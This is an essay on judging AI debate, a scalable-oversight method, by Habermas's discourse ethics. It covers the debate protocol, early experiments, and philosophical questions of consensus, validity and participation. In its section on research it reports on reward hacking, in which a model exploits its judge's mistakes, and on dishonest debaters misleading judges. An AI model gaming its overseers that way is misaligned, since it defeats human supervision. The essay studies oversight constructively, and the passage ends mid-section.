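# Judging AI Debate by Habermas's Discourse Ethics

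## AI debate and Habermas's theory of discourse

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI models, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which side wins. The method is part of a research field called scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

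Discourse ethics is a moral theory that the German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) set out in a series of essays from 1983 onwards. It holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected by it could accept it in a discussion that is open, equal and free of coercion. The theory is relevant to AI debate, although it is some thirty-five years older and has nothing to do with machines. A person who puts a moral question to two debaters and relies on the judge's verdict is relying on argument to show what is right, and Habermas's theory describes what an argument must be like before anyone may rely on it for that.

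### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit of training AI systems by human approval. A person who cannot do a backflip can still see whether a robot has done one, so the person's approval is good enough to train the robot. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed, and so may the criticisms of those criticisms. The paper proposes that two systems exchange such criticisms in front of a judge until they reach something that the judge can decide.

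In its simplest form the procedure has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. The reward is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Each debater therefore does best by maximising its own chance of winning.

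The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, for example that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing. The model is trained by self-play, the technique behind the strongest programs for chess and Go. Copies of it debate each other repeatedly, and it is trained on the verdicts to favour whatever wins. After training, the model can skip the debate, stopping at step 2 once it has given its answer. The verdicts would then have influenced the answer only through training, and the person who receives it may never see an argument for it.

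In step 2, the debaters choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one. The original design therefore does not require any debater to defend something false, although many later experiments assign the sides.

AI debate depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a dishonest debater will lose to an honest one, and self-play will teach both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They do not claim to have proved it, and they write that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

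"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. That answer is hard to assess on its own because there may be a better destination. The other debater, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge may well have felt sure of Bali, and then of Alaska, because a relevant fact did not come out until the next turn.

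The debate follows one line of objection and reply, and leaves out other things that bear on the choice, such as the beaches in Bali or the Alaskan summer. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered the Bali proposal by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural as a human conversation, in which both sides learn as they go, but they were interested in the end of training, when both debaters already make the best arguments available.

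Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to explain why one line of argument can be enough when the full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. Suppose the judge is a fast computer program, *H*, that outputs yes or no. If a single system proposes an answer *x* to a question *q* and the program checks it, the problem is whether some *x* passes, written ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). Problems of this form make up the class NP. If an opponent then looks for the most damaging reply, *y*, the problem becomes whether some answer survives every reply, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for every" (∀). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems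 that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

In a debate about arithmetic, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous number, too many for the judge to count. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. They divide that half again, and keep going until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. This exposes any false total, and the judge does little more than add, subtract and check one number. Irving and colleagues present the whole argument as an analogy, since human judges are not programs and trained models do not play perfectly. The prime-counting debate also depends on ending at an item the judge can check without help,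 and it is far from obvious that a dispute about a moral norm ever narrows to such an item.

### The first experiment and the research since

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six or four randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six and 48.2% with four. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One claimed the true digit, and the other committed itself to a false one. They then took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which picked the claimed digit that fitted those pixels better. The dishonest debater played nine games per picture, one for each false digit, and needed to win only one of them to win the picture. The honest debater still won on 88.9% of the pictures with six pixels and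 85.2% with four. When the dishonest debater did not have to commit in advance and could change its claim during the game, the honest debater's share fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

These are good results for a very simple case. No person judged the debates, the debaters were a search program that had learned nothing from debating, and neither side could lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues also tried an informal version in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and the honest side usually won. Yet they acknowledged that someone could easily accept debate for cats and dogs and remain "skeptical that debate works for complex moral questions", since people may not let anyone argue them out of a mistaken moral sentiment. Another paper of the same year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), raised a more general doubt about whether debate's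 central assumption holds outside domains where statements are easy to check.

By 2026 the evidence that debate helps judges is encouraging for humans and mixed for AI models. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on scientific and technological claims outside their expertise. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. For weaker AI judges, debate sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. Researchers have also begun to use debate to train models. Early attempts include *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and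 colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, reports what the team takes to be the first evidence that training by debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, provided that the trainers limit the length of the critic's statements.

The claims in Carro and colleagues' study and the mathematics problems on which Kenton and colleagues trained their model all had known right answers, because otherwise nobody could count how often a judge was wrong. But Kenton and colleagues list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which methods like debate are most needed, because these tasks have no known right answers. A judge's accuracy cannot be measured on such questions, but one can still ask whether the debate was the kind of argument whose outcome deserves acceptance. Habermas offers a worked-out standard for deciding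 this.

### Validity claims and two kinds of action

Habermas's discourse ethics begins with an account of what happens when one person says something to another. In his view, a speaker makes three validity claims with every utterance: that it is true, that it is right under the applicable norms, and that it is sincere. Speakers rarely state these claims, but they implicitly guarantee that they could give good reasons for them if asked. The hearer is free to accept or reject the claims.

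Suppose a neighbour knocks and says, "You ought to turn the music down, the baby is asleep." The listener can object in three ways. The baby may be awake, in which case the claim to truth fails. It may be three in the afternoon, when no norm requires quiet, in which case the claim to rightness fails. Or the neighbour may not care about the baby's sleep and simply dislike the music, in which case the claim to sincerity fails.

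It is doubtful that there are exactly three such claims. One critic observes that a hearer can also reject an utterance for its volume or style, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* concludes that the number three is an assumption of the theory and that Habermas's argument for it begs the question. For this report, the exact number matters little, as long as a hearer can challenge a statement on each of these grounds and a good answer on one does not settle the others. For example, a debater may cite only true facts and still argue for a norm that nobody has reason to accept.

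Habermas uses validity claims to distinguish two ways of getting others to do things. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by reaching an understanding about these claims. In strategic action, a person influences others to achieve his or her own ends. The neighbour acts communicatively if she gives her reason and lets the hearer accept or reject it, and strategically if she threatens to call the landlord. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes the strategic actor as working on another person's desires and fears to produce the behaviour the actor needs.

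Strategic action can also be hidden. If the neighbour has no baby and invents one, her lie works only because the hearer takes it for an ordinary, sincere statement. Habermas concluded from cases like this that strategic uses of language are parasitic on communicative ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most commentators think he never established so general a thesis. Several of them keep the distinction but point out that strategic actors need not be selfish, though Habermas tends to write as if they were. For example, a fundraiser for a famine charity who picks the most heart-rending photograph, whether or not it is typical, acts for other people's benefit, but the way the fundraiser moves donors is still strategic.

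### Discourse and its rules

Hearers usually accept what speakers claim. When a hearer rejects a claim, the parties can fight, bargain, drop the matter, or step back from what they were doing and argue about the claim. Habermas calls this last option discourse. He uses the word more narrowly than everyday English does, to mean argument that tests a disputed validity claim with the aim of reasoned agreement. By this definition, a sales pitch is not discourse, nor is a quarrel in which both parties only want to hurt each other.

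Habermas finds rules for this practice on three levels. There are rules of logic and meaning, such as the ban on contradicting oneself. There are rules for the individual arguer, who must assert only what he or she believes and must either justify an assertion on request or explain why not. And there are rules that protect the whole process from coercion, repression and inequality. On this third level Habermas takes over a list from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. The rules of discourse are these:

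1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part.
2. (a) Everyone may question any assertion. (b) Everyone may introduce any assertion. (c) Everyone may express attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No one may use coercion, internal or external, to keep a speaker from exercising the rights in (1) and (2).

Habermas treats the list as a sample and never gives a complete one. Rule (2c) belongs on it because desires and needs are part of the evidence in an argument about a norm, though they are irrelevant when geologists argue about the age of a rock. A norm affects people's lives, and the people affected usually know things about its consequences that nobody else does.

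In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) later reduced the conditions to the four he considered most important. Nobody who could make a relevant contribution may be excluded. All participants must have an equal opportunity to contribute, and they must mean what they say. Communication must also be free of coercion, so that only the force of the better reasons decides whether a participant says yes or no. Sincerity is now listed alongside the other three conditions. Habermas argues that if all four hold, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the outcome. He describes argument as a cooperative competition in which participants share the goal of agreement from the outset.

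### The principles (D) and (U)

Habermas moves from discourse to morality through two principles. He reworded both more than once, and this report uses the later versions.

The discourse principle, (D), concerns norms of action in general, both legal and moral. Under (D), only those norms are valid "to which all possibly affected persons could agree as participants in rational ...". The requirement of rational discourse excludes agreement that people give because they are tired, frightened or misinformed, and it also excludes bargains. Habermas contrasts the agreement he has in mind with a contract, which each party signs for private advantage. Participants in discourse have to find the norm acceptable for reasons they share.

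The universalization principle, (U), specifies what to look for when examining a moral norm, which (D) does not. Under (U), a norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept "the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance" for the interests and values of each individual. Applying (U) means supposing that everyone follows the norm, working out what would happen to each person, and asking whether all of them together could accept that without pressure.

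The 1983 version of (U) mentioned only interests, while the later one adds people's values. The 1983 version also required that those affected prefer the norm's consequences to those of the known alternatives, a requirement the later version omits. A reviewer who asks whether a debate has compared the norm with other options is therefore following the 1983 version more closely. Habermas hoped to derive (U) from the rules of discourse and an idea of what it means to justify a norm, but hardly anyone thinks the derivation succeeds.

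Habermas gives norms expressing human rights as examples of norms that pass. A ban on torture is one such norm. A norm that bars members of one religion from public office fails, because the people it bars could not freely accept its effects on them.

### From the ideal speech situation to unavoidable presuppositions

Before he listed rules for discourse, Habermas described an "ideal speech situation", a discussion in which all may take part equally and the outcome depends only on which argument is better. He wrote of it in lectures at Princeton in 1971 and in a 1973 essay on theories of truth. Many readers still associate the phrase with him.

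Critics also asked how anyone could know that a given description of the ideal speech situation was complete. If the description left out a necessary condition, some form of oppression could satisfy it and be deemed reasonable. The name invited misunderstanding too. A "situation" sounds like something that might exist, such as a perfect seminar or parliament that society should set about building, and critics could easily point out that no such place has existed or ever will.

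From 1983 Habermas preferred to speak of presuppositions of argumentation, meaning assumptions that people cannot avoid making when they argue in earnest. He identified them by looking for performative contradictions, in which the content of a statement conflicts with what the speaker must assume in making it. The standard example is "It is raining but I don't believe it." The sentence could be true, since it may rain while the speaker believes otherwise, but nobody can sincerely assert it. Something similar happens if a committee announces, "After locking out the people who objected, we all convinced ourselves that this norm is fair." The exclusion conflicts with the claim to have convinced one another, which implies that objectors had their say.

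For Habermas, the test identifies the rules but does not prove them. His colleague Karl-Otto Apel disagreed, believing that reflection on the presuppositions of argument could give ethics an ultimate foundation. Habermas's more modest position is easier to defend against the critics of the 1970s because it allows that his list of presuppositions could be wrong. If someone shows that the list permits a form of exclusion, or that people can argue perfectly well without one of its items, it has to change. The presuppositions also don't require that a perfect discussion ever take place, since people make them in ordinary, defective arguments that may not meet them.

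### Judging real discussions by an ideal that none of them meets

No actual discussion meets all four conditions, because someone affected is always absent, some people speak better than others, and time runs out. One might conclude that the standard is useless because every discussion fails it.

Habermas's early work shows how such a standard can be used to criticise actual practice. In 1962 he wrote a history of the public sphere, the realm between state and private life in which citizens discuss matters of common concern. The coffee houses, salons and journals of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries were in principle open to anyone who could read, regardless of rank, but almost everyone who took part was an educated man of property. Habermas granted this but held that these circles stood for principles they never fully realised, and he used those principles to criticise the public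 life of modern democracies. Workers and women who were shut out could use them too. The members already professed these principles, so they could not easily defend the exclusion without giving up their claim to speak for the public.

In *Ethics, Utopia, and the Critique of Utopia*, Apel treats communication free of domination as what Kant called a regulative idea, an aim that guides a long process of improvement. He does not expect power to disappear during this process, because free speech itself depends on a constitutional state strong enough to hold powerful interest groups in check. A real arrangement that uses power can therefore be closer to the ideal or further from it, depending on what the power protects.

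AI debate raises a difficulty that coffee houses did not, because it is at least doubtful that the AI debaters make Habermas's presuppositions. A developer might add that the procedure is an instrument for catching errors and need not be judged by whether it has heard all sides. For many uses the developer would be right. If a laboratory runs debates to find mistakes in mathematical proofs, inclusion and equal speaking rights matter very little, and the number of mistakes found is a better measure.

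Habermas's conditions apply to the verdict of an AI debate when someone puts it to a moral use. Suppose a hospital tells its patients that a norm for allocating scarce beds is right, and gives as its reason that the side defending the norm won an AI debate. The hospital is making a claim to rightness to people whom the norm affects. They may ask what reasons support the norm, how anyone tested those reasons, and whether people in their position had a hearing. The conditions apply because of the hospital's claim, regardless of what the debaters themselves are capable of.

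Some failures to meet the ideal also matter more than others. A reviewer can reasonably weigh a failure by how likely it is that meeting the condition would have changed the judge's decision or given affected people good grounds to reject the result. A limit of a hundred words per statement applies to both debaters and may change nothing, although it can hurt the side whose case takes longer to explain. The absence of the one group that the norm burdens is more serious, because its members may have the objection that would have decided the question.

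A reviewer of an AI debate on a moral question should answer six questions in this order, because the later ones do not apply if the debate turns out not to concern a moral norm.

1. Does the debate concern a moral norm, and if so, what could a verdict establish about it?
2. Who takes part? Do the people whom the norm affects speak for themselves, does someone else argue on their behalf, or does a single judge decide without them?
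3. Who may make assertions, who may question them, and who sets the options between which the judge chooses?
4. Do the debaters mean what they say, and what could sincerity amount to in a model that argues for an assigned position?
5. What persuades the judge: the reasons, or a bias, a trick of presentation or some form of pressure?
6. Can a contest in which each debater gains only by the other's loss serve agreement among the people affected?

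## What a verdict on a moral norm could establish

Suppose a hospital asks two debaters whether the patients with the lowest blood-oxygen readings should get the next intensive-care beds when beds run out, and the side defending the rule wins. What the hospital may conclude depends on what makes a moral norm valid. Habermas's answer began as part of a general theory of truth, which he later stopped applying to facts but still applied to norms.

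### The consensus theory and its revision

"Wahrheitstheorien", Habermas's 1973 essay on theories of truth, presents a consensus theory, in which a person who calls a statement true is claiming that everyone who could join a discussion of it would come to accept it. The agreement counts only if it is reached under the conditions of the ideal speech situation. Habermas meant the theory to cover norms as well as facts, since speakers can defend claims about both by argument. He left out sincerity because speakers cannot prove by argument that they meant what they said, and instead show it by how they act afterwards.

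A discussion can go as well as possible and still end in error. Physicists in 1850 had excellent reasons for accepting Newton's theory of gravity, and letting more people speak or removing every pressure to conform would not have supplied the observations that later counted against it. This is a problem for the theory that truth is whatever the exchange of reasons would lead to under the best conditions. This theory of truth does avoid a difficulty in the more familiar idea that a true statement corresponds to the facts. Nobody can compare a statement with the bare facts, because people can only offer further statements as reasons.

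By the 1990s Habermas had weakened the theory. In *Communicative Ethics*, he points out that a statement may be well justified and still not be true. He therefore connected truth with justification in every context, not only the speaker's own. Whoever asserts something undertakes to defend it against all future objections. In *Truth and Justification* (1999), he dropped even this account for factual statements. Whether a factual statement is true depends on an objective world that is the same for everyone, regardless of what people agree on. Argument remains the only way to find out, but an agreement under ideal conditions can be wrong.

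Habermas did not make the same change for norms. In the chapter "Rightness versus Truth", he holds that a norm's validity consists in ideal agreement. Braga explains in *Habermas e a questão do realismo moral* (2011) that this makes rightness a purely epistemic concept, meaning that a norm's validity is just its acceptability.

Habermas treats factual statements and moral norms differently because they concern different worlds. Water would boil at the same temperature even if nobody had ever agreed that it does. A rule about who gets a hospital bed belongs to the social world, which consists of relations between people and partly depends on what they believe and recognise. In Habermas's words, rational acceptability only "points to" the truth of a factual statement, but it "makes a constructive contribution to the validity of moral norms". People still cannot make any norm they like right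 by agreeing to it, because a norm has to win agreement within a structure of argument that they cannot choose.

The distinction also gives Habermas a reply to moral sceptics. They argue that a sentence is valid only if it is true, and true only if it corresponds to a fact. Since there are no moral facts, they conclude, nobody can justify a norm. Habermas agrees that there are no moral facts to describe, but he denies that truth is the only kind of validity. People establish both truth and rightness by giving reasons to one another, and for him this is enough to make moral judgments a matter of knowledge. But *On Jürgen Habermas’s Cognitive Theory of Morality* suggests that such a theory cannot ground any norm absolutely, because it treats moral judgments as knowledge without accepting moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks.

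### Three ways to read a verdict

AI debate is designed on the assumption that a question has a correct answer before anyone argues. The arguments help the judge find that answer, though the judge may still miss it. Habermas also assumes that a moral question has a single right answer, but he gives a different account of what makes it right. He holds that a norm is right because everyone concerned would accept it under ideal conditions.

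When the hospital appeals to the verdict, it could therefore mean that the verdict makes the bed rule valid, that the verdict is evidence that the rule is valid, or that the verdict predicts what everyone affected would agree to.

Under discourse ethics, the verdict of an AI debate cannot make a moral norm valid. It differs in this from a registrar's pronouncement that two people are married, which makes them married and leaves no earlier fact for the registrar to get wrong. The bed rule would need the agreement of everyone concerned to be valid, and a judge's choice between two debaters is not that agreement. Even if every patient, relative and nurse had agreed to the rule in an actual discussion, they could have been mistaken, because no actual discussion is ideal and somebody may later raise a good objection.

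Habermas also holds that when people agree to a norm, they express both their reason, by convincing one another, and their freedom, by understanding themselves as the authors of the norms they live under. An excellent debate could not make the patients the authors of the rule, even if it supplied reasons as good as any they could have found.

If the hospital offers the verdict as evidence, it is claiming that the rule is more likely to be valid than it seemed before the debate. How much more likely depends on how often the defending side wins when a norm is valid, compared with how often it wins when a norm is invalid. Bayes's theorem puts this as follows:

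odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × P(defence wins | norm valid) / P(defence wins | norm invalid)

Suppose the defence wins 80% of debates about valid norms and 20% of debates about invalid ones. Someone who gave the bed rule a 50% chance of being valid should raise that to 80% if the defence wins. If the defence instead wins 60% of debates about invalid norms, the same person should raise it only to about 57%. A debater that can argue persuasively for almost any norm will win often, so its wins are weak evidence that a norm is valid.

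Experimenters cannot measure these rates on disputed norms, because there are no agreed answers to check the verdicts against. They could instead run debates on norms that hardly anyone disputes, such as the ban on torture, and see whether the side defending the norm wins. This would be worth doing, since a procedure that fails on torture is not fit for anything harder. But a judge knows what to think about torture before the debate begins, so good results would be weak evidence that the procedure works for the allocation of beds, where the judge needs help.

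A forecast needs different support. The judge has to ask whether everyone affected could accept the rule. A judge instructed to reward the most useful true statement, or the better argument, is answering a different question. The debaters need to know a lot about the lives of the people affected. And the forecast has to predict what those people would accept after a free and informed discussion, which may differ from what they would tell a pollster today.

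The forecast is harder than it sounds because Habermas expects participants in discourse to revise their descriptions of themselves and others as they listen. A patient may start out believing that the sickest should always go first and end up thinking that those with the best chance of recovery should. The forecast must include such changes of mind, which the participants themselves could not reliably predict.

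Habermas's universalization principle, (U), requires that all concerned accept a norm jointly. This could mean that each person judges the norm independently and they all reach the same judgment, or that they all make a single judgment together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by the philosopher Christopher McMahon, who attributes the second idea to Habermas and thinks it incoherent, because if everyone withholds judgment until the others have judged, nobody has a reason to judge at all. Independent judgments are much easier to forecast, because a debater can go through the people affected, group by group, and ask whether each could accept the bed rule. A hospital that treats a verdict as a forecast should probably settle for forecasting independent judgments, though this may be less than Habermas had in mind.

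Forecasts have the practical advantage that a developer can partly test them. The developer could bring together patients, relatives and staff, give them time and information, let them argue about the bed rule, and compare their conclusion with the verdict. Their discussion would be imperfect, so a mismatch would not prove the verdict wrong. But if mismatches were frequent, the hospital would have to explain why anyone should believe the judge over the patients. Even a correct forecast that people would accept a rule does not replace their actual agreement, just as a friend who correctly predicts that you would lend her your car still needs you to say yes.

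In Habermas's theory, a norm's validity consists in ideal agreement, so any evidence that the bed rule is valid also helps forecast what people would ideally accept. For someone who thinks that a norm can be right or wrong independently of what anyone would agree to, evidence that the rule is valid need not help forecast agreement.

### Moral, ethical and pragmatic questions

All of this applies only if the debate concerns a moral norm. Habermas divides practical questions (questions about what to do) into three kinds, and people could put all three to an AI debate in much the same words.

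A pragmatic question is about how to reach a goal that the person asking already has. A city council might ask whether a tram line or new bus lanes would carry more commuters across the river for the money available. The answer depends on costs, passenger numbers and the city's priorities. Debating such a question is much like debating any other factual question, and later experience can show that the judge was wrong.

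An ethical question, in Habermas's sense, is about what is good for a particular person or community, given who they are and want to be. A lawyer might ask whether to leave her firm and take over her late father's farm. Two debaters could help her by pointing out considerations she has neglected. But the right answer for her may not be right for her brother, and even if everyone in the world agreed that she should go, their agreement would not show that she should.

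Moral questions, such as the hospital's question about beds, concern what is equally in the interest of all. (U) covers only moral questions. Habermas also holds that no ethical value can outweigh a valid moral norm, so the lawyer may choose the farm only if moral norms permit it.

Even a valid moral norm does not settle every case that falls under it. Doctors ought to tell patients the truth about a diagnosis, and they also ought not to cause needless suffering. A doctor whose patient is having a panic attack may have to choose between the two. Habermas leaves such cases to a separate discourse of application. There he adopts the legal theorist Klaus Günther's principle that people should choose the valid norm most appropriate to the situation, given all its relevant features. A hospital that wins a debate on its bed rule in general must therefore still decide whether the rule fits the particular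 patients it has to treat.

Habermas allows that people can treat many questions both ethically and morally, and the wording of a question does not always show which kind it is. In *Justification and Application* (1993) he considers whether abortion is a moral question at all. The parties may describe the problem in terms so bound up with their own identities and ways of life that no single answer is equally good for everyone. The moral question would then become the more abstract one of how people with such different convictions can live together fairly. A debate on whether abortion is wrong could therefore need a quite different assessment from a debate on what the law should permit.

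Many critics doubt that the line between ethical and moral questions is sharp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Seyla Benhabib, Thomas McCarthy and Hilary Putnam are among those who argue that values are part of Habermas's own idea of a valid norm. They have a point, since (U) refers to people's values as well as their interests. Matthias Kettner complains that Habermas drew the line by definition, and Rainer Forst is one of the few to defend it. In *Universalismo y pluralismo en la ética del discurso*, Cristina Lafont takes up the related question of how a moral question can have one right answer when people in modern societies hold such different values. She argues that one can defend a universal morality without denying this pluralism.

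A reviewer can distinguish ethical questions from moral ones well enough, even without a sharp line between them, by asking whose acceptance the answer would need. The lawyer's answer needs only her own acceptance, and perhaps her family's, while the hospital's needs the acceptance of anyone who might require a bed. If the debaters treat an ethical question as a moral one, the judge may impose one group's idea of a good life on everyone else.

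### When agreement is not available

When no norm is equally in everyone's interest, Habermas allows people to compromise. *Between Facts and Norms* (1992) sets three conditions for a fair compromise. Every party must do better under it than with no arrangement. It must exclude free riders, who benefit without contributing, and it must not exploit anyone by taking more from them than they get back. The parties may accept a compromise for different reasons, but they must accept a moral norm for the same reasons.

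Bargainers use threats and promises, so a compromise is fair only if the parties have roughly equal chances to pressure one another. Whether the rules of bargaining secure these equal chances is again a moral question, which calls for discourse. López de Lizaga (2008), in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, also examines the procedural difference between rational agreement and compromise. Procedure seems to be the right thing to examine, because the outcome alone may not show whether the parties agreed or compromised.

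Suppose a hospital and its nurses disagree about pay for night shifts, and no figure is equally in the interest of both. A judge who declares the nurses' figure the winner has not found a moral truth. The judge has not produced a compromise either, because neither side has agreed to anything. An AI debate could be more useful before the two sides bargain, to examine whether a ban on strikes would leave the nurses too weak to bargain fairly.

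### Objections to the theory

The discussion so far has largely assumed (U), even though its derivation failed. In 1983 Habermas tried to derive (U) from the rules of discourse, and then the discourse principle, (D), from (U). He later reversed the order and tried to derive (U) from (D). Among his followers and critics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names only William Rehg as someone who may think the derivation works.

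A group of utilitarians, who judge norms by the total benefit they produce, could follow the rules of discourse and still reject (U). Everyone in the group may speak, question any assertion and express any need, and nobody coerces anybody, yet they agree that a norm is justified if it produces the most benefit overall, even when it ruins a few people who could not freely accept it. An equal right to speak does not by itself give each person a veto over norms that harm their interests. To derive (U) from the rules, Habermas has to add that a justified norm must be acceptable to each person affected, and this is very close to what he set out to prove.

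Habermas replies that his argument is not circular, because the presuppositions of argumentation are not moral norms. The rule that nobody may be shut out of a discussion governs who may take part, and does not require norms of action to be universal. This answers the charge that he put morality into the rules at the start, but it makes the gap in the argument from the rules to (U) more obvious.

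Habermas came to present (U) as a hypothesis that participants could adopt as long as it proved useful and had no counterintuitive results. Several sympathetic readers think this hypothesis also needs support from his theory of how modern societies developed. Amy Allen objects that the theory treats European modernity as an advance on other ways of life. Benhabib's simpler alternative is to drop (U), keep (D), and admit that (D) rests on moral premises of universal respect and reciprocity.

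Benhabib's proposal seems the most honest, and a reviewer gives up little by adopting it. The hospital can still ask whether everyone affected could accept its bed rule, but it can no longer tell a utilitarian critic that he committed himself to this test merely by arguing.

Albrecht Wellmer, once Habermas's assistant in Frankfurt, attacked the consensus theory itself in *Ethik und Dialog* (1986). He argued that to find out whether an agreement is rational, one has to examine the reasons for it. Good reasons already support the conclusion, so the fact that everyone accepts them is not a further reason, and unanimity does not improve bad ones. Habermas could stipulate that people under ideal conditions know every relevant reason, but "what everyone would ideally agree to" would then just mean "what the best reasons support".

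Wellmer's objection applies even more strongly to a single judge's verdict. A patient who can follow a debate transcript should weigh the arguments and need not care who won. The verdict is useful mainly to people who cannot assess the arguments, and they have to trust the judge's competence much as they would a diagnosis.

Habermas came to accept much of this criticism for facts, but he has a better reply for norms. Unlike a fact, a norm restricts what people may do and imposes burdens they are expected to accept. Justifying it therefore requires showing, among other things, that they could accept it. Wellmer can answer that a person's inability to accept a burden is just one more reason against the norm. That may be so, but other people can easily get this reason wrong, and the person concerned is usually best placed to state it.

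Lafont (2002) goes further and proposes a realist reading of discourse ethics. Philosophers usually take Kantian moral theory to be constructivist and therefore opposed to realism. Lafont notes that Habermas and Rawls strengthen this impression by the way they understand their own theories, but she thinks Habermas could do without constructivism. On her reading, a norm is just if it is equally in everyone's interest. Whether it is doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and discourse is the best way to find out. This reading only has to assume that people have some interests in common, not that mysterious moral objects exist.

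The bed rule shows why her reading is attractive. Suppose that everyone affected discusses the rule freely and accepts it. Researchers then discover that the devices read too high for patients with dark skin, as they did with pulse oximeters. These patients have been waiting longer for beds than equally sick patients with lighter skin. We would naturally say that the rule was never equally in everyone's interest and that the agreement was a mistake. Habermas can say this too, because for him an agreement counts only if it survives later objections. But the agreement fails here because of a fact about the devices, as Lafont would expect.

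López de Lizaga sees Lafont as extending to morality the objections that philosophers had already raised against the consensus theory of truth, and he argues that her realism creates problems that are hard to solve within discourse ethics. Habermas could reply that people's interests are not all settled before discussion, because people discover in it what they care about and sometimes change it. Correcting the oxygen readings would not settle how to weigh one patient's present danger against another's better chance of recovery. Those affected would still have to work that out, and it is not obvious that there was a fact about their common interest before they did. Lafont's reading is more convincing about the consequences of a norm, while Habermas's is strongest on how people should weigh those consequences against each other.

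### Keeping the conditions without the consensus theory

Someone who sides with Wellmer or Lafont can still use Habermas's conditions. Inclusion, equal speaking rights, sincerity and freedom from coercion can be marks of reliable inquiry even if they have nothing to do with what makes a norm right. Similarly, researchers who test a new drug try to keep patients from knowing whether they have received it, because this makes the trial more trustworthy even though the patients' ignorance isn't part of what makes the drug work.

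Other evidence can then make up for a condition that the debate did not meet. People with chronic lung disease often have low oxygen readings when they are no sicker than usual, so the bed rule may favour them over patients in greater danger. Suppose none of them took part in the debate, but the debaters had a careful survey of such patients and dealt with the problem properly. Their absence did little harm for a reader who cares only about reliability, but for Habermas something is still missing, because nobody can say "yes" or "no" for another person. The hospital might be able to say that its rule is probably right, but not that these patients had agreed to it.

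Such a reader, unlike Habermas, also has to test empirically whether each condition makes error less likely, since that is the only reason the conditions matter on this reading. The answer may vary from one kind of debate to another. Judges might decide worse when more people speak, for example, because they lose track of the arguments. The reader would then have a reason to limit the number of speakers, while Habermas would want the judges to have more time.

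## Who takes part: everyone affected or one judge

The hospital's bed rule affects patients who will need intensive care, their relatives, and the nurses and doctors who must carry it out. An AI debate on the rule can go ahead without any of them. Habermas's first condition for discourse concerns who may take part.

Habermas states the condition in different ways, and each version includes different people. The rule he takes from Alexy admits everyone who can speak and act. His later list forbids excluding anyone who could make a relevant contribution, which would let in a lung specialist who lives abroad and will never need one of the hospital's beds. The discourse principle, (D), refers to everyone the norm could affect, including newborn babies and sedated patients, who cannot speak. Intensive care patients are often unconscious when the bed rule applies to them. But almost anyone might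 need such a bed one day, so most of the people affected are well enough to discuss the rule now.

### Why Habermas wants a real discussion

Kant's categorical imperative tells a person to act only on a principle that she could will to become a universal law. She can apply this test alone. A hospital director, for example, might imagine being each kind of patient in turn and conclude that she could want every hospital to follow the bed rule. Habermas therefore calls the test monological and contrasts it with his own dialogical test, which people have to carry out together.

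In Habermas's view, Kant could rely on a test that one person carries out alone because he tacitly assumed that people live in much the same conditions and have much the same interests. If they do, the director can learn how a patient sees the rule by asking how she would see it in the patient's place. The assumption fails where people disagree about what makes a life good. Suppose the director imagines living on a home ventilator, decides by her own values that she would not want to, and so sees little wrong with a rule that puts ventilator users last. A user who enjoys her work and her grandchildren would give a very different account of what she would lose under the rule.

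Habermas therefore wants each person to examine the norm from their own point of view and from everyone else's. He took the idea from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who called it ideal role-taking. In a summary by Thomas McCarthy that Habermas adopted, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the emphasis moves from what each person can will without contradiction "to what all can will in agreement to be a universal norm". Habermas says a person may still judge a norm alone, but she has more to justify than under Kant's test because she must account for how the norm looks to people unlike herself.

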